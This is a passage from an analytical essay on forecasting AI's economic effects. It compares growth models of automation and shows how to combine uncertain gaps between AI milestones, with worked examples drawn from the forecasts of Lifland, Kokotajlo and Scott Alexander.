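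These results depend heavily on σ. If workers move to the remaining tasks, automating half the tasks raises output 2.7-fold when σ is 0.3, fourfold when it is 0.5 and tenfold when it is 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the American economy, but those measure substitution between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that this elasticity differs from the one between tasks when firms can also switch a task from workers to machines. This switching makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are, so the lower values of σ are probably the better guide. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

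The simple model also overstates how much automation raises output, because it assumes AI work is unlimited and free. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI adds nine times as much work as people already do on each task, full automation raises output only tenfold. How much work AI can do depends on the number of chips, which the model leaves out.

### When growth keeps accelerating

Automating a fixed set of tasks raises output once. Growth stays high after that only if something keeps expanding. The AI workforce can keep expanding in a way the human workforce can't, because firms can build more AI workers.

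According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson argued in a 2021 report that growth had sped up for most of history because better technology fed more people, who in turn improved technology. This loop broke around 1900, when rising incomes stopped producing larger families. If AI can replace workers, an economy can again turn extra output into extra labour. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson gave explosive growth this century a 30% probability, conditional on sufficiently advanced AI.

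Erdil and Besiroglu first calculate what happens if technology stands still and the economy simply builds more machines and AI workers. If an AI worker costs *c* dollars in hardware and electricity, and the economy invests a share *s* of its output, growth exceeds 30% a year when

*c* ≤ *s*^(10/7) × $150,000

They estimate *c* at $15,000, based on 2023 hardware prices and a central estimate of the computation a human brain performs. The economy then has to invest at least 20% of its output, which is an ordinary rate. If the brain estimate is ten times higher, *c* is $150,000 and the economy would have to invest all of its output. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, so a tenfold fall would take a little over eight years. The growth delay might therefore be most of a decade if AI could do all work but was expensive to run. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots,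 which would lengthen the delay.

Epoch AI's *GATE* model works in a similar way. AI turns labour into something the economy can accumulate, while overall productivity stays fixed. The model adds a penalty for building too quickly. To add an amount *I* to a capital stock of *K*, the economy has to spend

*I* + *a* × *I*² / (2*K*)

The parameter *a* is measured in years. If *a* is four years, expanding the stock by 5% in a year costs 10% more than the price of the equipment alone, and expanding it by 50% costs twice that price. *GATE* users can also choose whether displaced workers move to other tasks or leave the labour force, the two cases in the example above.

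*GATE*'s growth forecasts are biased in both directions. In its standard version, an imaginary planner who values all the benefits of research decides how much to invest. Real companies capture only some of those benefits and would invest less, so Epoch AI warns that this version may be much too optimistic and lets users reduce the returns. But the model also leaves out gains in overall productivity from AI doing research in fields other than AI. Including them would make growth faster.

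Automating research is what allows growth to accelerate without limit. In Erdil and Besiroglu's version, output depends on technology *A* and capital *K*, which now includes AI workers:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^β

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

The first exponent, β, measures how much output rises when the economy has more of everything except ideas. The term *A*^(−φ) makes ideas harder to find as technology advances. In the long run, doubling research spending multiplies *A* by 2^(λ/φ). Growth accelerates without limit if

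β + λ/φ > 1

because doubling all the inputs then more than doubles output, and the extra output pays for the next doubling sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be about 0.32 from American data, so the condition holds if β is above 0.68. If two identical factories make twice as much as one, β is 1 and the condition holds easily. It could fail if land or some other input that nobody can expand becomes important.

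Passing this test does not make growth explosive straight away. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the accelerating path by

d*Y*/d*t* ∝ *Y*^*c*

where *c*, no longer the cost of an AI worker, is now a number above 1. If growth starts at a rate *g*, it follows that

years until 30% growth = (1/*g* − 1/0.30) / (*c* − 1)

With *c* = 1.25, an economy that starts at 5% annual growth takes about 67 years to reach 30%, one that starts at 10% takes 27 years, and one that starts at 20% takes 7 years. The delay depends mostly on the size of the first jump in growth. A model that predicts a singularity may still predict decades of growth below 30%.

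### Which loops have to close

Economists disagree about whether automated AI research would be enough on its own to transform economic growth. In a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it alone.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds links between kinds of research. For example, better software helps people design chips, and better chips help them write software. Higher output also pays for more research of every kind. Growth becomes explosive when these technological and economic loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research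 and just 5% of work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

That result is striking because the simulation starts so far from full automation. It makes a forecast for automated AI research much more relevant to growth than Trammell and Korinek's review suggests. But the six-year figure comes from one simulation, and the strength of the loops is uncertain. In September 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still left to future work the task of estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with economic feedback included.

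Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough probabilities that each loop could sustain accelerating AI progress by itself: 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Chip production is the loop most likely to sustain acceleration, but it also requires the most construction, so a forecaster who relies on it should expect a longer delay than one who relies on software alone.

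Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions the standard models' assumption that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. A million AI researchers may not be able to divide a problem into a million useful parts, especially if each part depends on the result of another. The essay still describes a technological explosion as probable, but the usual evidence comes from far smaller numbers of researchers and may not apply at that scale.

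### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several American industries and estimate how much of each task machines did in different years. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If firms had automated nothing new after 1950, productivity growth since then would have been 87% lower. Jones and Tonetti call their measurement of automation "heroic", and the percentages depend on the accuracy of ChatGPT's information about past production.

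In Jones and Tonetti's explanation, the gains from automation come gradually. When a firm first switches a task to a machine, the machine costs about as much as the worker did. The gains come later because machines improve faster than people, by 3.6 percentage points a year in private business and 9.5 in the computer industry. They simulate the future at both rates.

At the private-business rate, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. The path is almost the same for 75 years whether or not machines can eventually do everything. At the computer industry's rate, growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060. If people always have to do some tasks, growth instead eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which is 0.5% a year in the model.

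Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback between automation, ideas and output with a number Φ. If Φ is above 1, growth accelerates without limit. Below 1, and if the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth settles at

Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

The computer industry's Φ is 2.06. For private business it is 0.95, which with population growth of 1% gives an eventual growth rate of 19%. This rate is very sensitive to Φ when Φ is near 1. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9%, and 0.97 would give 32%. We therefore can't determine from the historical data whether growth will eventually pass 30%, although the model implies that growth will rise slowly.

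Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take weak links. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), also disputes the pace of automation. The post cites a rate of 13% by 2040 for the fastest scenario, somewhat above the figure in the March version of the paper, but Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then because automation will come sooner.

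This second objection matters more for converting forecasts. Jones and Tonetti's model produces its own date for automation by extending past improvements in machines. A forecaster who expects full automation in 2035 can't read growth for that year off the model's graph, because in most of the simulations people still do many tasks in 2035. The forecaster would have to put the 2035 date into the model and run it again.

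### How long after full automation

The table shows what each work implies about the delay. None of them gives a single interval that applies to every forecast.

| Work | Starting point | Delay until explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2021 growth report | AI that can replace most workers | No interval; 30% chance this century |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI that can do most or all tasks | No interval; about even odds this century, and almost immediate if AI workers are cheap |
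| *GATE* | Full automation | No fixed interval; depends mainly on how fast the economy can add chips and other capital |
| Jones and Tonetti, private-business rate | Automation continues at its historical pace | More than 50 years from now, if ever |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry rate | Machines take over every task | Short; growth explodes as the last weak links disappear |
| Davidson and colleagues (2026) | Full automation of software research, 5% elsewhere | Less than six years |

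Models that assume full automation and cheap AI workers predict explosive growth soon after the last tasks are automated, or even before. Long delays come from slow adoption, expensive AI or tasks that AI can't do. A forecaster who puts 20 years between "full automation" and explosive growth should therefore explain which of these will hold growth back. If the reason is that AI still can't do some essential tasks, then full automation hasn't happened yet, and the 20 years should come before that milestone.

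### What economists expect

Survey respondents forecast much lower growth than these models do. The table shows forecasts of American growth in 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid until 2030, taken from the survey by Karger and colleagues described earlier. The range runs from the median 10th-percentile answer to the median 90th-percentile answer.

| Group | Median forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
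| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |
| AI experts | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |

Even the optimistic end of each range is far below 30%. The survey can't show how many respondents considered explosive growth possible, because the researchers cut off forecasts at 10% when they combined the distributions. Some AI experts gave answers well above that limit.

Economists most often justified their forecasts by arguing that AI would spread slowly and unevenly, citing electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. In the rapid scenario, some worried that social unrest or a mass exit from work could reduce output. The median economist expected labour force participation to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall to AI.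 If so, most displaced workers would have moved to other tasks, the more productive case in the task-based model.

In the economists' rapid scenario, American output in 2050 is 25% larger than in their overall forecast, which already allows for some AI. In the labour-only model with σ = 0.5 and workers moving, a 25% increase requires AI to take over just 11% of tasks, or 14% with Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3. Yet the scenario describes AI that can do most tasks as cheaply and reliably as people. To forecast so little growth from such AI, the economists must be assuming very slow adoption, much tighter bottlenecks, or large losses elsewhere in the economy. They may also have been reluctant to forecast growth that no rich country has sustained.

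Low growth estimates from other economists often concern much weaker AI. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, and a model by Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year after AGI. Acemoglu considered realistic near-term adoption, while Korinek assumed machines that can do nearly everything, so it would be a mistake to average their results.

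### Objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine reasons why advanced AI might not cause explosive growth. They judge each one "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent it, but put the overall chance of explosive growth this century, given AGI this century, at about even. These judgements can be consistent. If five independent objections each had a 15% chance of being decisive, there would be a 44% chance that none was. Several objections depend on σ, so they would tend to succeed or fail together, which raises the chance that none succeeds.

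**Bottleneck tasks.** Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's favourite example. A desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but American growth has stayed near 2%. The task-based model explains this. If software accounts for 2% of output and becomes unlimited, output rises by only about 2% when σ is 0.5 and nobody changes jobs. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that large gains will not come until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

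This is good evidence against inferring explosive growth from a narrow milestone such as the automated coder, but weaker evidence against inferring it from AI that can do nearly everything. Suppose people insist on human teachers, therapists and other workers for a quarter of all tasks, and σ is only one third. Output still rises eightfold if displaced workers move to those jobs. Growth would exceed 30% a year if this took less than about eight years. Erdil and Besiroglu think people would reserve only 5–10% of tasks for humans, which would allow far larger gains. Unreliable AI could limit growth in the same way as these preferences, since firms would need people to supervise it.

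Governments could restrict the training of AI or reserve certain work for people. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that governments could keep this up for decades, because AI offers large economic and military advantages and becomes cheaper to train as algorithms improve. They compare AI to nuclear weapons and textile machinery. Treaties have slowed but not stopped the spread of nuclear weapons, and smugglers carried textile technology out of England despite bans on exporting the machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers.

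The English example is only partly relevant. England tried to keep other countries from getting its machines, while a law requiring human doctors limits what people may do within a country. Such a law is easier to enforce, and the groups it protects have reason to defend it. A few countries that allowed full automation could still grow explosively, but growth in world output would pass the 30% threshold later, once those countries had become a large enough part of the world economy. Even a temporary ban can prevent explosive growth by spreading the gains over more years. A fourfold increase in output means growth of about 32% a year if it takes five years, but only about 10% a year if it takes 15.

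Production needs land, energy and materials as well as labour. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people could use about a thousand times as much energy as they do now, and build on about a hundred times as much land. If resource use had to rise in step with output, land would allow a hundredfold increase in output, or about 18 years of growth at 30% a year. Physical limits would therefore allow explosive growth to start, but would eventually end it.

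The speed of construction is a more serious constraint. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year, with a peak of around 15%, so the 30% threshold is twice the fastest rate in Erdil and Besiroglu's comparison. They think AI could help build factories fast enough to reach it. Slow automation in general raises the same objection. They think the longest plausible delay between AI's first large effects and full automation is 30 to 40 years. If output rose 10,000-fold, growth would average 36% a year over 30 years but only 26% over 40. Growth tends to be fastest at the end, so some years would probably exceed 30% even if the rise took 40 years.

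Growth statistics may miss improvements that are free or come in new products. Past omissions have been small. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added about 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014. A much faster transformation could cause larger errors, but those errors would have to be enormous for 30% growth to be recorded as 3%.

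GDP values goods at their prices, so as AI makes a task cheaper, doing more of it adds less and less to measured output. In the task-based model this is accurate, because people gain little from more of something they already have in abundance. This means GDP could grow slowly even while chip production, energy use or military power grew explosively. A government concerned about those would do better with a forecast of the physical quantity itself, such as Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil's 2023 estimates of when energy use would rise a thousandfold.

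## Carrying uncertainty through a chain of gaps

The date of a capability, the adoption delay and the growth delay are all uncertain. Adding their medians, a common shortcut, can give a date years away from the median of their sum.

### Why medians don't add up

Suppose milestone A is equally likely to arrive in 1, 3 or 11 years, and the gap between A and milestone B is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9 years. The medians are three years and two years, so adding them puts B five years away. The table shows when B could arrive, depending on how the date of A and the length of the gap are related.

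| Date of A and gap | Years until B | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2, 3, 4, 5, 10, 12, 12, 13, 20 | 10 | 9 |
| Short goes with short, long with long | 2, 5, 20 | 5 | 9 |
| Short goes with long, long with short | 5, 10, 12 | 10 | 9 |

If the date and the gap are independent, all nine combinations are equally likely, and B takes ten years or more in five of them, because one long wait is enough to make B late even if the other is short. The shortcut works in the second row because the case with the median date also has the median gap. When a later date always comes with a longer gap, as in that row, every other percentile adds up too. Averages add up in all three rows.

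Medians also add up for independent waits with symmetrical distributions, but forecasts for AI milestones usually have a long right tail.

Mathematicians call the calculation in the first row a convolution. It is the first section's formula for the case where the gap doesn't depend on when A arrives.

For example, B arrives in year 12 if A takes 3 years and the gap takes 9, or if A takes 11 years and the gap takes 1. Each combination has a probability of 1/9, so the total is 2/9.

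If the date and the gap depend on each other, the forecaster needs their joint distribution. The easiest method is Monte Carlo simulation, in which each run draws a date and a gap together and adds them. The forecaster can link the draws by picking similar percentiles for the date and the gap and looking up both values, or by letting the same inputs determine both, as the AI Futures Project's model does.

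Simulation also allows a forecaster to change the distribution for A without losing the link between A's date and the gap that follows. In August 2026, Halstead disagreed with the model's dates for the automated coder (AC). He reweighted the simulations so that the AC dates matched his own forecast, then read off the TED-AI dates. Each simulation kept its own gap (apart from his caps and minimum), so if early AC dates came with short gaps in the model, they still did after the reweighting.

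The problem grows with the number of gaps. In their April 2025 forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic divided the path from a benchmark of AI research tasks to the superhuman coder into seven gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without outside feedback. Lifland's medians for the seven add up to 42.5 months of progress at the 2024 pace. They sampled the gap lengths with a positive correlation because whatever makes one ability hard to achieve probably makes the others hard too. If the gaps were perfectly correlated, the total would have a 10% chance of being under 6.3 months, the sum of the seven 10th percentiles. If they were independent, such a short total would be extremely unlikely because all seven would have to be short by coincidence. The correlation therefore matters most when estimating the chance of very early arrival.

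### How the spread grows

The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, shows how dependence affects the spread:

Var(B) = Var(A) + Var(gap) + 2 × Cov(A, gap)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if late dates tend to go with long gaps and negative if they tend to go with short ones. It equals the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. Suppose the standard deviation is four years for the date of A and three years for the gap.

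| Correlation between date and gap | Standard deviation of B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 years |
| 0.5 | 6.1 years |
| 0 | 5 years |
| −0.5 | 3.6 years |
| −1 | 1 year |

If the date of milestone A has a standard deviation of four years, the gap to the next milestone has a standard deviation of three years, and the two are independent, then the standard deviation of the later milestone's date is √(16 + 9) = 5 years. A forecaster who only shifts A's distribution later by a fixed interval leaves the standard deviation at four years, which is too narrow unless A's date and the gap are clearly negatively correlated.

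### Converting backwards

Sometimes a forecaster has given a date only for the later milestone, and a reader wants the earlier one. It seems natural to take the distribution for B and subtract a randomly drawn gap. In the independent case above, B has a standard deviation of five years and the gap has one of three, so this gives

√(25 + 9) ≈ 5.8 years

But the true figure for A is four years. The subtraction has added the gap's uncertainty a second time instead of removing it.

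The mistake is to treat the gap as independent of B. Even if the gap has nothing to do with A's date, it helps to determine B's, because a long gap makes B late. The covariance between B and the gap is nine, the variance of the gap, and including it gives the right answer:

Var(A) = 25 + 9 − 2 × 9 = 16

The three-point example shows what goes wrong. If B arrives in year 2, the gap must have been one year. Subtracting a random gap would also try two years and nine, and nine would put A seven years in the past. Of the 27 combinations of B and gap, four put A in the past, and the possible dates run from −7 to 19 years instead of from 1 to 11. The correct formula uses the probability of each gap given the date of B:

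P(A in year *a*) = Σ P(B in year *b*) × P(gap = *b* − *a*, given B in year *b*)

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate dates of infection from dates of reported cases. Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020), in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, warn that subtracting delays drawn from a distribution can introduce bias. The usual alternative is deconvolution, which estimates the original curve that would produce the observed one once the delay is added. *A decoupled ensemble framework for real-time nowcasting of COVID-19 case numbers* applies it to Hong Kong. The method first combines the delays from infection to symptoms and from symptoms to report by convolution, then works back from reported cases to infections.

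Deconvolution should work less well on AI forecasts. Epidemiologists can measure delays in past patients, but nobody has observed the gap between AC and TED-AI. A forecaster's distributions for B and the gap may also be inconsistent with A and the gap being independent. If B has a standard deviation of five years and the gap has one of six, independence would give A a variance of 25 − 36 = −11, which is impossible. Either the forecaster believes that later dates for A go with shorter gaps, or at least one of the distributions doesn't reflect what they believe.

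### What links the date and the gap

Some bottlenecks slow progress both before and after the first milestone. If experiments need so much computing power that faster coding hardly helps, AI tools speed up research less, which delays AC and lengthens the step from AC to a superhuman researcher. Feedback from automated research shortens both waits. These shared causes largely explain why early dates go with fast takeoffs in the AI Futures Project's model.

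Slower growth in computing power also makes the gap after a milestone longer if the milestone is reached later. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that computing power would grow half as fast from 2029, because companies could not keep increasing their spending at the same rate. They also assumed that computing power had been responsible for half of AI progress, so progress would fall to 75% of its old pace. If a gap takes 24 months at the old pace, the same work would take 32 months at the new one. The gap would then be 24 months after a milestone reached in January 2026, but 32 months after one reached in January 2029.

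The stock of computing power has the opposite effect, which is one reason Kokotajlo suggested that a late start could lead to a very fast takeoff. His other reason is that the first methods to reach the milestone will probably use computing power inefficiently. If AC needs an enormous data centre in 2040, AI researchers who find a way to run it on a tenth of the chips can immediately run ten times as many copies.

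The sign of the correlation may therefore depend on why AC is late. If AC is late because research is hard to automate, the gap should be long. If one missing ability held AC back while chips accumulated, the gap could be very short. A forecaster could simulate the two cases separately and weight them by probability, which is easier to defend than a single correlation chosen by intuition.

### Milestones that never arrive or arrive out of order

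A later milestone may never follow an earlier one. Suppose milestone A has an 80% chance of ever arriving, and milestone B has a 70% chance of following if A arrives. B then has a 56% chance of ever arriving, and its median is the date by which it has arrived in 50/56, or about 89%, of the cases where it ever does. If the chance of B following A is 60% instead, B has a 48% chance of ever arriving and therefore no median date, although A still has one.

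If B never arrives in some simulation runs, the forecaster should count its date in those runs as later than every other date. Discarding those runs gives the median only for runs in which B arrives, which is earlier than the median for all runs. The variance formula can't be used here, because a date that may never come has no finite variance.

Even a small chance of a long delay to the first milestone carries over to every milestone that depends on it. In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. If a milestone requires AGI, he should give at least a 6% chance that it won't have arrived by 2050 either, however short he expects the gap between the two to be.

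The formula for B's date also works when B arrives before A, as long as the sum includes cases where A arrives after the year in question. In the earlier example of steady automation, growth passed 30% seven years before full automation. If full automation arrives in 2045, growth passes 30% in 2038. Someone calculating the chance of 30% growth by 2040 would miss this case if they only counted cases where full automation arrives by 2040.

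### Scott Alexander's forecasts

Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026) forecasts a date for AGI and several gaps between AGI and later milestones. Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The gaps all start from AGI, so they should not be added to one another.

| Milestone after AGI | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within | Sum of medians |
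|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does half of knowledge-work jobs (the "diffusion gap") | 3 years | 10 years | Not given | 2044 |
| AI clearly smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years | 2038 |
| Superintelligence that could advance technology by a century in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years | 2044 |
| Point of no return | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years | 2044 |

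Adding the medians gives 2044 as the year when AI is in half of knowledge-work jobs. But in the scenario Alexander considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and more than half of jobs are automated by the late 2030s.

The two are compatible, because with such a long tail the most likely path can be earlier than the median. The scenario starts three years before the median date for AGI and has a gap of roughly six to eight years, which is below the median but not unusual. (It also refers to "jobs" in general. If that includes physical work, it is a harder milestone than half of knowledge work.)

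However, Alexander's median may not be 2044, because the published numbers show only that it is no earlier than 2030. AI can do half of knowledge work before 2030 only if AGI arrives by 2027 or the gap is under three years. Each has a 25% chance, so the chance of at least one is no more than 50%. The median could be arbitrarily late, because the gap has a 50% chance of exceeding ten years and the numbers don't limit how long it could then be.

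Alexander left out the 75% figure for the diffusion gap as "irrelevant", arguing that other changes would have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then. A full calculation requires that figure. A rough test could assume that AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2027, 2030, 2039 or 2060, with one date for each quarter of Alexander's distribution, that the two shorter gaps are two and six years, and that the date and the gap are independent.

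| The two longer gaps | Median for half of knowledge work | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 15 years | About 2044 | 31% |
| 18 and 50 years | About 2052 | 25% |

The missing part of the distribution moves the median by about eight years, but the scenario remains plausible in both rows. The shorter gaps fit Alexander's remark about obsolescence if superintelligence soon takes over the remaining work. But Alexander gives a 25% chance that superintelligence comes more than 50 years after AGI, and in those cases something other than superintelligence would have to end the diffusion gap. Alexander attributes almost all of the chance of a diffusion gap above ten years to regulation, which could last for decades.

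Dependence matters more for the early dates. Multiplying the two 25% chances gives a probability of about 6% that AGI arrives by 2027 and AI does half of knowledge work within another three years. That probability would be 25% if early AGI always brought a short gap, and zero if it always brought a long one.

Alexander gives reasons why an early AGI could be followed by either shorter or longer gaps. He expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research, to bring AGI forward and to shorten the gaps to genius-level AI and superintelligence. AI that good could also organise its own adoption. But he expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028, which could slow progress just after an early AGI. If AGI comes late, offices might already have spent 15 years adapting to weaker systems. AI could be doing half of knowledge work before it can do 90% of it, so the diffusion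 gap can be negative, most plausibly when AGI is late.

Alexander also infers from the medians of four and ten years that AI will surpass human geniuses before ordinary AGI has finished spreading "in most timelines". This is probably right, but it depends on how the two gaps are related, which the medians don't show. There is a 75% chance that the first gap is under ten years and a 50% chance that the second is over ten years, which guarantees only a 25% chance of that order. If the gaps are independent, the probability is between 44% and 81%, and smooth curves through Alexander's figures give about two-thirds.

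The forecast for the point of no return, after which humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them, depends on several gaps at once. Alexander thinks it probably requires either genius-level AI that is in wide use or superintelligence with some unknown amount of adoption, and calls the estimate a "hand-wavey attempt to multiply some of the others". For the first route, the relevant date is the later of two milestones. If the gaps are independent, the chance of completing this route within ten years is 75% × 50% = 37.5%. Superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving in the same period. If it needed no further adoption, the chance of completing at least one route would be

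1 − (1 − 37.5%) × (1 − 50%) ≈ 69%

If all the gaps were perfectly correlated, the chance would be 50%, the figure Alexander gives. He may have assumed this correlation, or he may have lowered the estimate because superintelligence would need time to spread.

All of these dates assume no international pause on AI research and no catastrophe such as a nuclear war. Astral Codex Ten gives about a 40% chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return, which it suggests could buy 20 to 50 years. If every such pause came before AI did half of knowledge work and delayed that milestone by decades, and if pauses were equally likely on fast and slow paths, the unconditional median would be roughly the date at which the no-pause forecast reaches 50/60, or 83%. Alexander expects pauses to be more likely when AGI takes longer, so the early dates should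 change less than this calculation suggests. Calculating the unconditional median would require the probability of a pause for each AGI date, the chance that it comes before AI does half of knowledge work, and the length of the delay.

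## How large the conversion error has been

Nobody can yet measure the error in a published gap between two of these milestones, because the automated coder (AC), TED-AI and explosive growth have not arrived. The available evidence is indirect and comes from forecasters revising their own gaps, overruling their models and disagreeing with one another, and from a few related short-range forecasts that have resolved.

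### Lifland's gap over nine months

In April 2025, Lifland put AGI one year after the superhuman coder (SC). By January 2026, Lifland's medians for AC and TED-AI were nearly three years apart. A reader who added one year to Lifland's early 2032 date for AC would have put TED-AI in early 2033, two years before the date Lifland gave.

Lifland's AGI median moved three and a half years later, from mid-2031 to January 2035, if a year given without a month means the middle of that year, as on the AI Futures Project's graph. About 1.6 years came from the later coding date and about 1.9 from the longer gap between coding and AGI. The conversion from coding to AGI therefore contributed at least as much to the revision as the coding forecast did.

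Some of the 1.9-year increase reflects the change from SC to AC, which is slightly easier and so further from TED-AI. If the two coding milestones are six months apart, the distance from the same milestone to TED-AI grew by about 1.4 years.

The three years between Lifland's medians is also longer than the typical wait. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance of getting from AC to superintelligence within one year and a 60% chance within three. Interpolating between these gives a median gap of a little over two years. TED-AI can't arrive after superintelligence, so Lifland's median gap from AC to TED-AI must have been no longer than that.

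Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo's medians for both milestones moved about a year and a half earlier but stayed about one year apart. Assuming a one-year gap would have worked well for Kokotajlo's forecasts and badly for Lifland's.

### Forecasters against their own models

In January, Lifland moved the model's AC date 1.5 years later and its TED-AI date 1.5 years earlier, which halved the gap between them. The model must therefore have put AC in the second half of 2030 and TED-AI in mid-2036, almost six years apart.

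Lifland's AC date of early 2032 could convert to a TED-AI date of early 2033 using the rule from the previous April, January 2035 using Lifland's own judgement, or about the start of 2038 using the model's gap between the two milestones. By August 2026, Kokotajlo was also shortening the model's takeoff by hand, according to the AI Futures Project.

Changing the model made a larger difference than adjusting its output. The AI Futures Project reported that the December 2025 model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. The predicted time from there to superintelligence also increased. It was about 13 months in the April 2025 forecast, which covered only a coder that arrived in March 2027. The new model, which covers every arrival date, gave a 43% chance of it taking less than three years.

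### Disagreement about the gap

The next table compares four forecasters. The TED-AI dates for Kokotajlo and Lifland are their January medians moved a year and a half earlier, roughly the change that the AI Futures Project announced in April. Greenblatt's entries come from a comment on that announcement. The August dates for AC are from Lifland and colleagues.

| Forecaster | AC, April 2026 | TED-AI, April 2026 | Distance or gap | AC, August 2026 |
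|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | About mid-2029 | About 1 year | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Mid-2030 | About mid-2033 | About 3 years | January 2030 |
| Greenblatt | Before Lifland's | After Lifland's | More than 3 years | – |
| Halstead | – | – | Median gap of at most 5 years (August) | January 2029 |

In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland were two years apart on AC and four years apart on TED-AI, so half of their disagreement about TED-AI was about what happens after coding is automated. In August they were still about two years apart on AC, and Lifland agreed with a reader that their difference over TED-AI had stayed about the same. They work in the same group, use the same model and define the milestones the same way, yet using one's gap between AC and TED-AI to convert the other's forecast would produce a two-year error.

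The November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues imply a much shorter wait. No superhuman AI researcher (SAR) existed yet, but Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. If TED-AI can't arrive before a SAR, even the least confident of them must think a SAR arriving by the end of 2027 would have at least a 35% chance of leading to TED-AI within 14 months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but also expects TED-AI to follow quickly.

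Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to this step. The November forecasts rest largely on METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has accelerated, which is evidence about AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often think that AI will lack data from other fields, and faster AI research at one company does not show that they are wrong. After reading METR's report, someone with that view could move their date for SAR several years earlier without changing their date for TED-AI.

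Tadepalli also questions how much of the acceleration comes from AI. Using a model by Greenblatt, Tadepalli calculates that progress would be 1.24 times as fast if computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, without any extra help from AI. To explain most of METR's result, AI would have to make each researcher about seven times as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company in that position would sooner fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median answer was to give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's computing power. By Tadepalli's calculation, this implies that AI makes them only 1.3 times as fast and speeds up overall progress by 10–12%, whereas Lifland and colleagues inferred 70% for Anthropic. The two companies may differ, and Tadepalli thinks the true figure is somewhat above 12%.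 Still, a conversion that starts from an estimate of how much AI helps can be badly wrong because that estimate is wrong.

### One forecast converted eight ways

The table compares the published gaps by adding each one to Lifland's August 2026 median for AC, which is January 2030. This calculation treats SC as if it were AC and the distance between medians as a fixed gap. It also assumes that a gap estimated for one arrival date holds for another. The last column lists any further assumptions.

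| Source of the gap | Gap | Median for TED-AI | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2025 | 1 year | January 2031 | None |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | About 1 year | About January 2031 | His view of takeoff fits Lifland's AC date |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast, April 2025 | At most 13 months | By February 2031 | TED-AI comes no later than superintelligence |
| Davidson's own view, 2023 | 3 years | January 2033 | AC arrives when AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks |
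| Lifland, January 2026 | About 3 years | About January 2033 | None |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | More than 3 years | After January 2033 | None |
| Halstead, August 2026 | At most 5 years | By January 2035 | Only his caps on the gap matter |
| AI Futures Model with Lifland's inputs, January 2026 | About 6 years | About January 2036 | No correction for hardware research or the wider economy |

The results range from January 2031 to about January 2036, depending on the choice of gap. That five-year spread is about twice the 2.6 years between the 10% date and the median in Lifland's original forecast. The forecast's 10% and 90% dates are 43 years apart, but nearly all of those years fall after the median.

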